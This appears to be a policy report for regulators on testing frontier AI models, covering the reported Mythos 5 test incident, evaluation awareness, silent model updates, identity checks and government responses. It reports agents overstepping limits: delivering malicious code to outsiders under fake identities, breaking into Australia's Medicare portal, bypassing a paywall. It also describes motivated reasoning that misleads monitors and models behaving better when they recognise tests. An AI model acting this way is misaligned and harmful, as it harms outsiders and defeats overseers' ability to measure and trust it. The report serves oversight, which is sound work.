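Bot Mutiny summarises Anthropic's own replays of the run. In replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, but this fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" kept the model going.

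The two sets of replays appear to conflict on whether a warning helps. This may be because they started at different points. UK AISI restarted the model when it was about to submit the malicious code, while Anthropic found its large effect when starting from earlier in the run. Anthropic also edited the model's own reasoning, whereas UK AISI edited a summary of events. If the momentum explanation is right, short tests will tend to make an agent seem more responsive to warnings than it is late in a long task.

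Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning, but this helped them less than one might expect because many of Mythos 5's written justifications were wrong. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead people or software monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct.

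With the filters off and the model's reasoning in full view, a government institute could establish what the model did and under which conditions. Its researchers suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they could not confirm this because only the developer had the training records that might explain the behaviour. This supports the argument by Casper and colleagues for outside-the-box access.

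### Eight models in the same scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each gave a model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often eight models targeted outsiders instead.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
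|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

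GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go further. A regulator that saw only the first column would mistake a lack of ability for good behaviour.

Opus 5.5's measured failure rate of zero is also less precise than it looks. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 per cent implies about 300 runs or more. If Opus 5.5 also had 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on its failure rate. If repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, the number of independent trials is closer to 100 and the upper bound is closer to 3 per cent.

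### Models that recognise a test

The last column of the table matters because a model that recognises artificial conditions may not behave as it would in use. It may attack because it concludes that the outsiders are simulated and expects no harm, in which case the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because the model may hold back if it concludes that somebody is testing its alignment.

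Later OpenAI models recognised the simulation more often. GPT-5.5 stated that its tools' results were fabricated in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 89 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident.

The main difficulty with Anthropic's models is that they recognise alignment tests. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test in only 2 per cent of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned one much more often and attacked far less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether this improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. The institute's view that nobody can yet tell seems safer. AISI's researchers read the replays of Opus 5.5 and found that the model generally did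 not attack once it suspected an evaluation, so awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement.

A model that recognises tests could misbehave much more often in use than its test results suggest. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves at rate *q* in the rest. The measured rate is then (1 − *a*) × *q*. If the model recognises 90 per cent of tests and misbehaves in 1 per cent of all test runs, it misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it does not recognise. At the same recognition rate, 300 clean runs would put *q* below about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

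Measuring *a* is the hard part. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the idea of an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified one. The higher figure may include guesses prompted by the question, and the lower one misses any recognition that the model did not write down. A regulator with a retail account can ask the model the same question but usually cannot read its reasoning.

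Test environments can also reveal who is running the test. In April 2026, UK AISI staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment, according to an entry in *Updates on AISI's work*. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Anthropic also argues in the report that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed is very unlikely, based partly on an assessment of its models' alignment. That part of the argument would be weaker if the models recognised more of the tests than Anthropic thought.

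Bad test results are still useful when a model recognises the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Good behaviour in a test deserves more doubt, especially if the model often identifies tests.

### Why a retail test might have missed it

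Most regulators could not have bought Mythos 5, which is available by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic sells Fable 5 more widely, with cyber safeguards that it says would have flagged the behaviour immediately. A regulator that set Fable 5 the same task would probably have recorded that the safeguards worked, but learned nothing about what the model would have done without them.

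A score would not have revealed the incident either. In the worst run, the model reached its text limit before finishing, so a results sheet would have recorded only a failed attempt. The institute learned of the attack because its security staff noticed odd network traffic and colleagues then read the transcript.

Propensity tests also detect only the kinds of misconduct they are designed to detect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. UK AISI later applied improved versions of those tests to several Claude models, including Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5. Fake identities and pressure on a stranger came to light in a hacking exercise not designed to measure propensity.

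In its published risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date but added that it could sometimes take "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that the company also thought this model probably posed its greatest alignment-related risk so far. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a skilled mountain guide, who leads climbers to more dangerous places. A regulator could have learned from the report which behaviour to look for, but not how often to expect it.

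For people who use only the retail product, the safeguards against hacking may well be enough, and UK AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But a cyber filter would not react if an agent in a benefits office invented a missing document. Bot Mutiny also reports that, during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall to obtain vote counts from the US state of Georgia, without anyone asking it to. Anthropic (2026) describes another case from outside the laboratory, in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind. These two cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs, but neither arose in a hacking test.

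A regulator could test a retail model for the same tendency by giving it long office tasks that contain an obstacle and involve no hacking. It should simulate the email accounts and databases rather than use real ones, and have people read the transcripts. It should also record, as the institute did, how far each run went, from investigating an outsider, through creating a fake identity, to delivering an attack. In the institute's scenarios, every model often took the first step, while most rarely or never took the last, so a small test is more likely to catch the early steps than an attack.

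## Whether the model tested is the model being served

Developers often change a product without changing its name, so a test result can go out of date unnoticed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days users were posting examples of the model flattering them and praising plainly bad ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said on 2 May that results from its automated tests and a trial with a sample of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but no test before release had measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

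A regulator with a business account would probably have missed the change too. OpenAI sells dated versions of its models to programmers separately from ChatGPT, and the dated versions of GPT-4o did not change.

### What can change under the same name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes between changes to the model, the software around it, and the interface people use. The examples in the table come from that paper, Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026).

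| What changes | Example | What an outsider can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a name | DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases in nineteen months | Usually a clear difference in answers; DeepSeek also listed the releases |
| The precision of the weights | Six of seven hosting companies do not say what precision they use | Often a difference at four bits per weight, seldom at eight |
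| The system prompt | Grok ran on X with altered system prompts in three incidents in 2025 | Often a difference, because the prompt affects most answers |
| The filters | Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights | A difference only on requests near the filter's limits |
| The host | Microsoft's Azure adds content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply | A difference when the same requests go to both hosts |
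| The servers and their software | Faults in 2025 degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | Little, if most requests still work; these faults went undetected for weeks |

Even a dated model version may not behave the same over time. Facchini asked models from five providers how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One of them, a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 2025, answered the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and again a year later. Facchini measured nine biases and found a change in their combined pattern that would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. For example, a premium for founders with French names had disappeared. The strictest test could not confirm any of the nine changes individually, and outputs alone could not show whether OpenAI had altered the model or only the way it runs.

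The main bias, which favoured graduates of elite universities, appeared in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, whichever model was answering. An old audit may therefore still point to a real problem after its figures are out of date.

Developers also retire models on their own schedule. Of the four models Facchini audited in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1, although its policy is normally to give six. No contract Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model.

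### A two-sample test, step by step

A regulator that suspects a change can compare the served model's answers with a reference set. For an open-weight model, it can generate the reference set from the published weights. For a closed model, it has to save answers on the day of its safety test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a widely used version of this comparison.

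1. Choose about 25 prompts and fix the settings, including the maximum length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Gao and colleagues used fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the served model, or 250 from each.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt two at a time, position by position, and record how often they match.
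4. Add the average similarity among the reference answers to the average similarity among the served answers, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two groups.
5. Shuffle the answers into two random groups, repeat the calculation about 1,000 times, and count how often chance alone gives a result as large as the real one.

Suppose two reference answers match in 20 per cent of positions on average, as do two served answers, but a reference answer and a served answer match in only 17 per cent. The result is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.17 = 0.06, whereas it should be close to zero if both groups came from the same model. If only eight of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.06, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

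At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, an unchanged model will fail about one test in twenty. A regulator that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year, so it should repeat a failed test before contacting the developer.

### How often the test works

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They quantised some, storing the weights less precisely to save memory and money, and watermarked others, adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. In the median case the test detected the alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. It almost always detected when one model replaced another, but it caught only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

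They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) at nine companies selling access to Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints deviated from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as if the company had substituted a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

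A host can fail an identity test without cheating. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that one host failed Gao's test every time because it left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the failure rate fell to 21 per cent. *CertClaim* (2026) adds that identity tests generally assume a deployment never changes, although a host may have permission to change its settings.

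A dishonest host could also evade the test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a host that sent only a fifth of requests to a cheaper, quantised copy of the model, and Gao's test did no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself was even less useful, because models could usually name their family but not their size or precision, and a system prompt instruction could make them give another company's name.

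Zhu and colleagues designed their own test to be harder to evade. It sends 100 ordinary user requests to the served model, once each, and has a trusted copy answer each request 100 times. It then scores every answer by how predictable its words are under the trusted copy, and ranks the served model's answer to each request against the trusted copy's 100. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest.

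They measured detection rates as the share of requests sent to an altered model ranged from none to all. Averaged over that range, the test caught hidden jailbreak prompts 86 to 90 per cent of the time and four-bit quantisation 39 to 64 per cent of the time. It mostly missed eight-bit quantisation, as did Gao's test. Because the test needs a trusted copy of the model, a regulator can use it to check a local company that hosts an open-weight model but not to check OpenAI.

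### Watching for changes every hour

Some APIs return log-probabilities, which carry much more information than the words alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. The log-probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

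It was also more sensitive. On 290 altered copies of five small models, it gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Gao's test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, so customers of a local host should not assume that published weights mean a stable service. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. This is compatible with Facchini's result, because most of the year between the two GPT-4.1 audits came after the monitoring ended. Nobody has confirmed the 37 cases. Two of the companies the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

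Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities, but the 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a model normally begins its answer the same way every time. On these prompts it alternates between the two tokens, and a tiny change in the weights can make it produce one of them consistently.

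Fewer than 1,500 requests were enough to find such prompts for most of the commercial APIs tested. Once they are found, the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only the words. The customer must be able to set the temperature, and Facchini reports that Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept that setting.

Neither method shows what changed or whether the change matters for safety. A regulator could use one as an alarm and repeat its safety tests when the alarm goes off. It should also send a fixed set of borderline and harmful requests every week or so, because a harmless prompt such as the letter "x" won't trigger a filter for bomb-making instructions and so can't reveal whether that filter has changed.

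Contracts may obstruct this work. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers either ban benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses in terms broad enough to cover it. A public regulator is hardly a competitor, but if its procurement contracts include a right to test, that right should explicitly cover benchmarking.

### Resellers in countries the developer does not serve

Checking that the model served is the model tested matters most where people cannot buy from the developer. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and unofficial resellers sell access there instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

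Zhang and colleagues examined 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven failed the fingerprint check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Harmfulness scores ranged from below the official figure to nearly double it.

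Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint match is only probable evidence of which model answered. Their results cover three services, chosen partly for their popularity. The drop in accuracy would matter to a health ministry whatever the cause. A regulator in a country with many resellers should test what they sell as well as the official product, since a system card describes only the official product.

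### Proving identity without handing over the weights

A statistical test can show that two models differ, but it cannot prove that they are the same. Developers could supply stronger evidence. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine developers publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the safety report. Only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated, but some of its scores are the highest from several internal versions.

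The cheapest improvement is version pinning, where a customer requests a fixed, dated version and the developer promises not to change it. The customer usually pays nothing extra, though the developer has to keep old versions running. Pinning alone doesn't prove which version is running, because the version name in each reply is only the developer's claim. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that Facchini found, but it excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

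A developer could also publish a signed hash of the model. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different string. The signature shows who issued the hash. Calculating a hash takes hours at most, even for the largest models. If the developer published one when it ran its safety tests, it could not later pass off a different file as the one it had tested.

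For a closed model, only the developer can see which file produced an answer. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as a way to verify that the model served is identical to the one tested, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the file that matches the hash.

Hashes can also help with planned changes. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a method in which the developer specifies the requests on which an update may change the model's behaviour, then commits to that description by publishing its hash. An auditor can then check whether behaviour stayed the same on all other requests. The experiments covered models of up to 72 billion parameters. A regulator could accept a routine update on this basis without repeating every test, if the developer agreed to make the commitment.

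Secure hardware can connect the hash to the model's answer. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When this area starts up, the chip hashes the software and weights loaded into it, then signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. A customer who checks the signature knows which files are running, including the system prompt and filters if the developer put them inside the sealed area.

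Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an eight-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at a time, the chip produced 3 per cent less text and took 16 per cent longer to begin each answer. They did not test a frontier model, which runs across many chips. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale. The developer would have to rebuild its service around the sealed area and tell outsiders which hash to expect. The customer would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which for most importing countries is another foreign company.

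A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer first commits to its weights, much as it would with a hash. It can then prove that those weights generated each answer, without revealing them. Only the developer can make the proof, because only it has the weights.

Until recently, proving cryptographically which model produced an output was far too slow. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The paper proposes a much faster method that commits to a record of the calculation in about six milliseconds, then reveals the values along selected paths through the network. But the method's proofs disclose some of the weights, which the developer of a closed model may refuse to allow.

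Newer systems produce full proofs faster. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token and FlashProve at 0.56, partly because of better hardware. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, proving a 1,000-token exchange would take about 50 minutes with zkLLM and about one minute with FlashProve, if proving time rose in proportion to model size. That is still too slow for proving every answer at a company that handles millions of conversations a day.

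A regulator could have the developer log every answer and then demand proofs for only a random sample. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs would take one chip about five hours. If all 300 were valid, the rule of three would put the share of answers from any other model below about 1 per cent. This is already computationally feasible, but no importing country can yet make a developer do it.

### What Britain learned from Huawei's source code

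More access would not by itself remove the problem, as Britain found with telecoms equipment. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to check the equipment it sold to British networks for security risks. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could read the source code. From 2014 an oversight board, later chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported every year on the evaluation centre's work.

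Before network equipment can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into a binary, the file that the machine executes. To show that the code they had read was the code in use, the staff needed to compile it and get the same binary that the equipment ran. Huawei's build process was so complex and poorly controlled that they struggled to do this. The board reported in 2019 that work on a few products had exposed wider flaws in the process. Until Huawei fixed them, nobody could be confident that the inspected code matched the software in British networks.

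In both 2018 and 2019, the board said it could offer only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. The centre had also found serious defects in the code, which the National Cyber Security Centre attributed to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. So the inspections produced useful evidence about how Huawei wrote software, even though they could not establish exactly which software was running.

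In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and officials doubted that they could vouch for products built with replacements.

The European Commission would face a similar problem if it demanded a model's weights. Matching weights should be easier than matching Huawei's binaries, because a developer does not compile weights. But the developer may convert them to a lower precision, which changes the hash. The Commission would still have to use its access to the developer's servers to check that customers' requests reach those weights through the same system prompt and filters it had tested.

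## Three cases in which regulators acted on a foreign model

In 2025 and 2026, governments responded to a break-in by an OpenAI agent, sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, and DeepSeek's handling of personal data. None of them relied on inspecting a model. They acted on much less information than British officials had about Huawei, whose source code they could study for almost ten years before ministers ordered its equipment out of 5G networks. With Grok and DeepSeek, officials could see enough from outside to act within weeks, but Australia learned of the break-in only because OpenAI wrote to it.

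### The agent in the Medicare portal

Services Australia, a federal agency, runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website lets the public look up figures on medical services. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

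The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, gives the date as 18 June, which was still the date in California.

According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the model found it could send the server commands through the portal's public pages without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, then created a small test file and read it back, which means it could write to the server as well as read from it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

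The tabled documents are good evidence of what officials knew and when, but they largely repeat OpenAI's account of what the agent did in June. Services Australia's own tests confirmed that the vulnerability existed, which makes the account more credible but does not establish what the agent took. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained no personal details, but the government has not published the evidence.

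### How Australia found out

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while investigating its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. The table shows how the news spread from there.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
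| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 23 September | Albanese tells the public | 96 |

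OpenAI accounts for most of the delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and now thought it better to "inform even with partial information". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* quotes him on the choice of inbox as saying staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

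The government was responsible for the last nine days. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it reached a team that fixed faults in websites. That team did its job, but the AI Safety Institute, the body most likely to ask why a model had done this, knew nothing about it. A country that wants developers to report incidents also has to make sure the reports reach someone who understands them.

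A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay only in part. OpenAI would have had to give notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach began. The breach went undiscovered for the first 54 of those days. To discover it sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they worked, or Services Australia would have had to notice the intruder.

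Services Australia apparently did not notice the breach. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). That answer makes OpenAI look slightly better by crediting it with coming forward, but it fits the record, because the agency still had not detected the June break-in when it found the email in September. UK AISI's security staff, by contrast, caught their runaway agent in July because they were monitoring traffic from their own test system.

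### Counting the other sites

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' access to several government websites. The company named four agencies, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026): Services Australia, the health institute, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau.

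OpenAI did not think the health institute's case met its criterion for disclosure, because the access "seemed consistent with public access", according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). But in Information Age's timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data at the institute's site before it turned to Medicare. Both accounts can be true if the attempt failed and the agent saw only public pages. Under OpenAI's criterion, a regulator might not hear about failed attempts, which it would want to know about because they show what a model is inclined to do before it does any damage.

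In the week before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed another incident, this one involving the New South Wales national parks service. Information Age put the total at five or more federal and state sites, while Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a sixth. Worldwide, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended.

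All of these figures come from OpenAI's search of its own records, which goes back to November 2025. The company said it was using about 7,000 processors to search 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, or over US$15 million a month. Few importing countries could repeat the search even if OpenAI gave them the data. A regulator that doubted the total would do better to check a random sample of the runs that OpenAI had cleared.

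At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because an earlier Anthropic search had missed a serious case. Orr also could not say whether customers had used Claude against Australian systems. He cited the company's "zero data retention" policy, and a reporting duty cannot produce records that a developer does not keep.

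### What Australia has announced and what is law

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. They covered reporting duties, information sharing within government, what AI firms should have to disclose, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations, but not its findings, and accepted them all.

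Coverage that day differed. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported Albanese's promise of a new regulator, compulsory reporting of breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the published review created no new duty. Both were right, because the Prime Minister was describing laws he intends to pass, while the review mostly recommends that officials consider options. The table uses the recommendations as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

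| Measure | What the government has said | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Albanese called it mandatory; recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" | No duty and no start date |
| Protection for companies that report early | Recommendation 4 is to explore options, including for near misses | None adopted |
| AI safety regulator | Albanese announced one that could enforce "significant penalties" | Announced only; a bill is planned for 2027 |
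| Independent evaluation of models | One of six obligations under consideration | No duty on developers |
| "Failure to prevent" offence for developers | Recommendation 8 is to consider it | No such offence |

The government could act faster on its own systems. In September it ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). That was sensible, because a more secure portal helps keep out any intruder, whoever built it, but the review gives Australia no information about the model.

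Recommendation 3 would meet part of the four-part test for reporting duties. It names triggers and calls for a time limit, but the bill would have to settle who receives the reports and what the penalty is. The triggers, "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", are well chosen because neither depends on whether the company has put the model on sale.

Rules that apply only once a model is sold would have missed this incident, because the model was, in PM&C's words, "non-public". The dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers models in testing arises from the same problem. One of Australia's six proposed obligations would avoid it by requiring companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. Still, when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

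Britain has a similar gap, even though its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps to fill, including controls on internal deployment and training, legal powers to obtain access to models, and mandatory incident reporting.

Some existing law applies to what happens inside a laboratory. Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, said that AI companies calling for more regulation may not know how far "they are regulated already", and that they had largely ignored cybersecurity rules. But The Guardian reported in November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident.

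OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now gives agents stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the June activity and alerted staff. The government has published no independent check of either claim. If OpenAI allowed it, an outsider could test the second claim fairly easily by running the current monitoring on the record of the June run and checking whether it produces an alert.

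### Grok's images in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs other people had posted. Grok posted many of the results as public replies, so regulators could see them with only a browser.

Researchers could also estimate the scale of the problem without xAI's help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X in eleven days. It judged that 101 were sexualised and appeared to show children. Scaled up, that is about 23,000 images, with a sampling error of around 5,000 either way. The first governments to act did so without this estimate, which the group had not yet published.

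The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report offending images, and the commission objected that this did not address the tool's design. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later. Neither needed an AI law, because both already had powers over online content. Users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

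On 9 January, X had restricted image editing in replies so that only paying customers could use it. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying customers, and that X would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. These changes cannot be attributed to Indonesia and Malaysia alone, because Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January and other governments were also pressing the company.

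The second measure matters to other importing countries because it varies by location. Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about whether a developer will give every market the same safeguards, and in this case the developer openly chose not to. A country where such images were legal could expect less protection from the same model.

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, saying X had put the required safeguards in place and that Malaysia would keep monitoring. Its announcement included no test results. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X described the changes in a letter. The ministry said it would keep testing the service and would block it again if it found violations.

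Reuters published a more informative check. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, just after X announced the new limits, and with 29 of 43 in late January. These results show that the announced limits left a large gap, at least in those two countries. They do not show that the product was improving, because a fall from 82 to 67 per cent could easily be chance in samples this small.

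A regulator in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could have repeated the exercise in an afternoon with local accounts and willing colleagues. Testing for the worst category of harm, sexual images of children, would have been harder. Creating such an image is a crime in most countries, even to test a safeguard, so the regulator would need legal authority first.

### DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. The privacy authorities that acted against it were concerned with how the company handled users' data, not with the model's outputs. Much of their evidence was public, including DeepSeek's statement in its privacy policy that it stored personal data on servers in China.

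On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected, where the data came from, what its legal basis was for using them and whether it kept them in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer "entirely insufficient" and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

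The Garante based its order as much on DeepSeek's refusal to answer as on its own findings. This precedent is useful to a regulator with little technical capacity, provided the law lets it treat a refusal to answer as grounds for action. But DeepSeek's website stayed reachable from Italy after the app was no longer available there, and the Garante had no obvious way to tell whether DeepSeek was obeying the order, which the company considered invalid.

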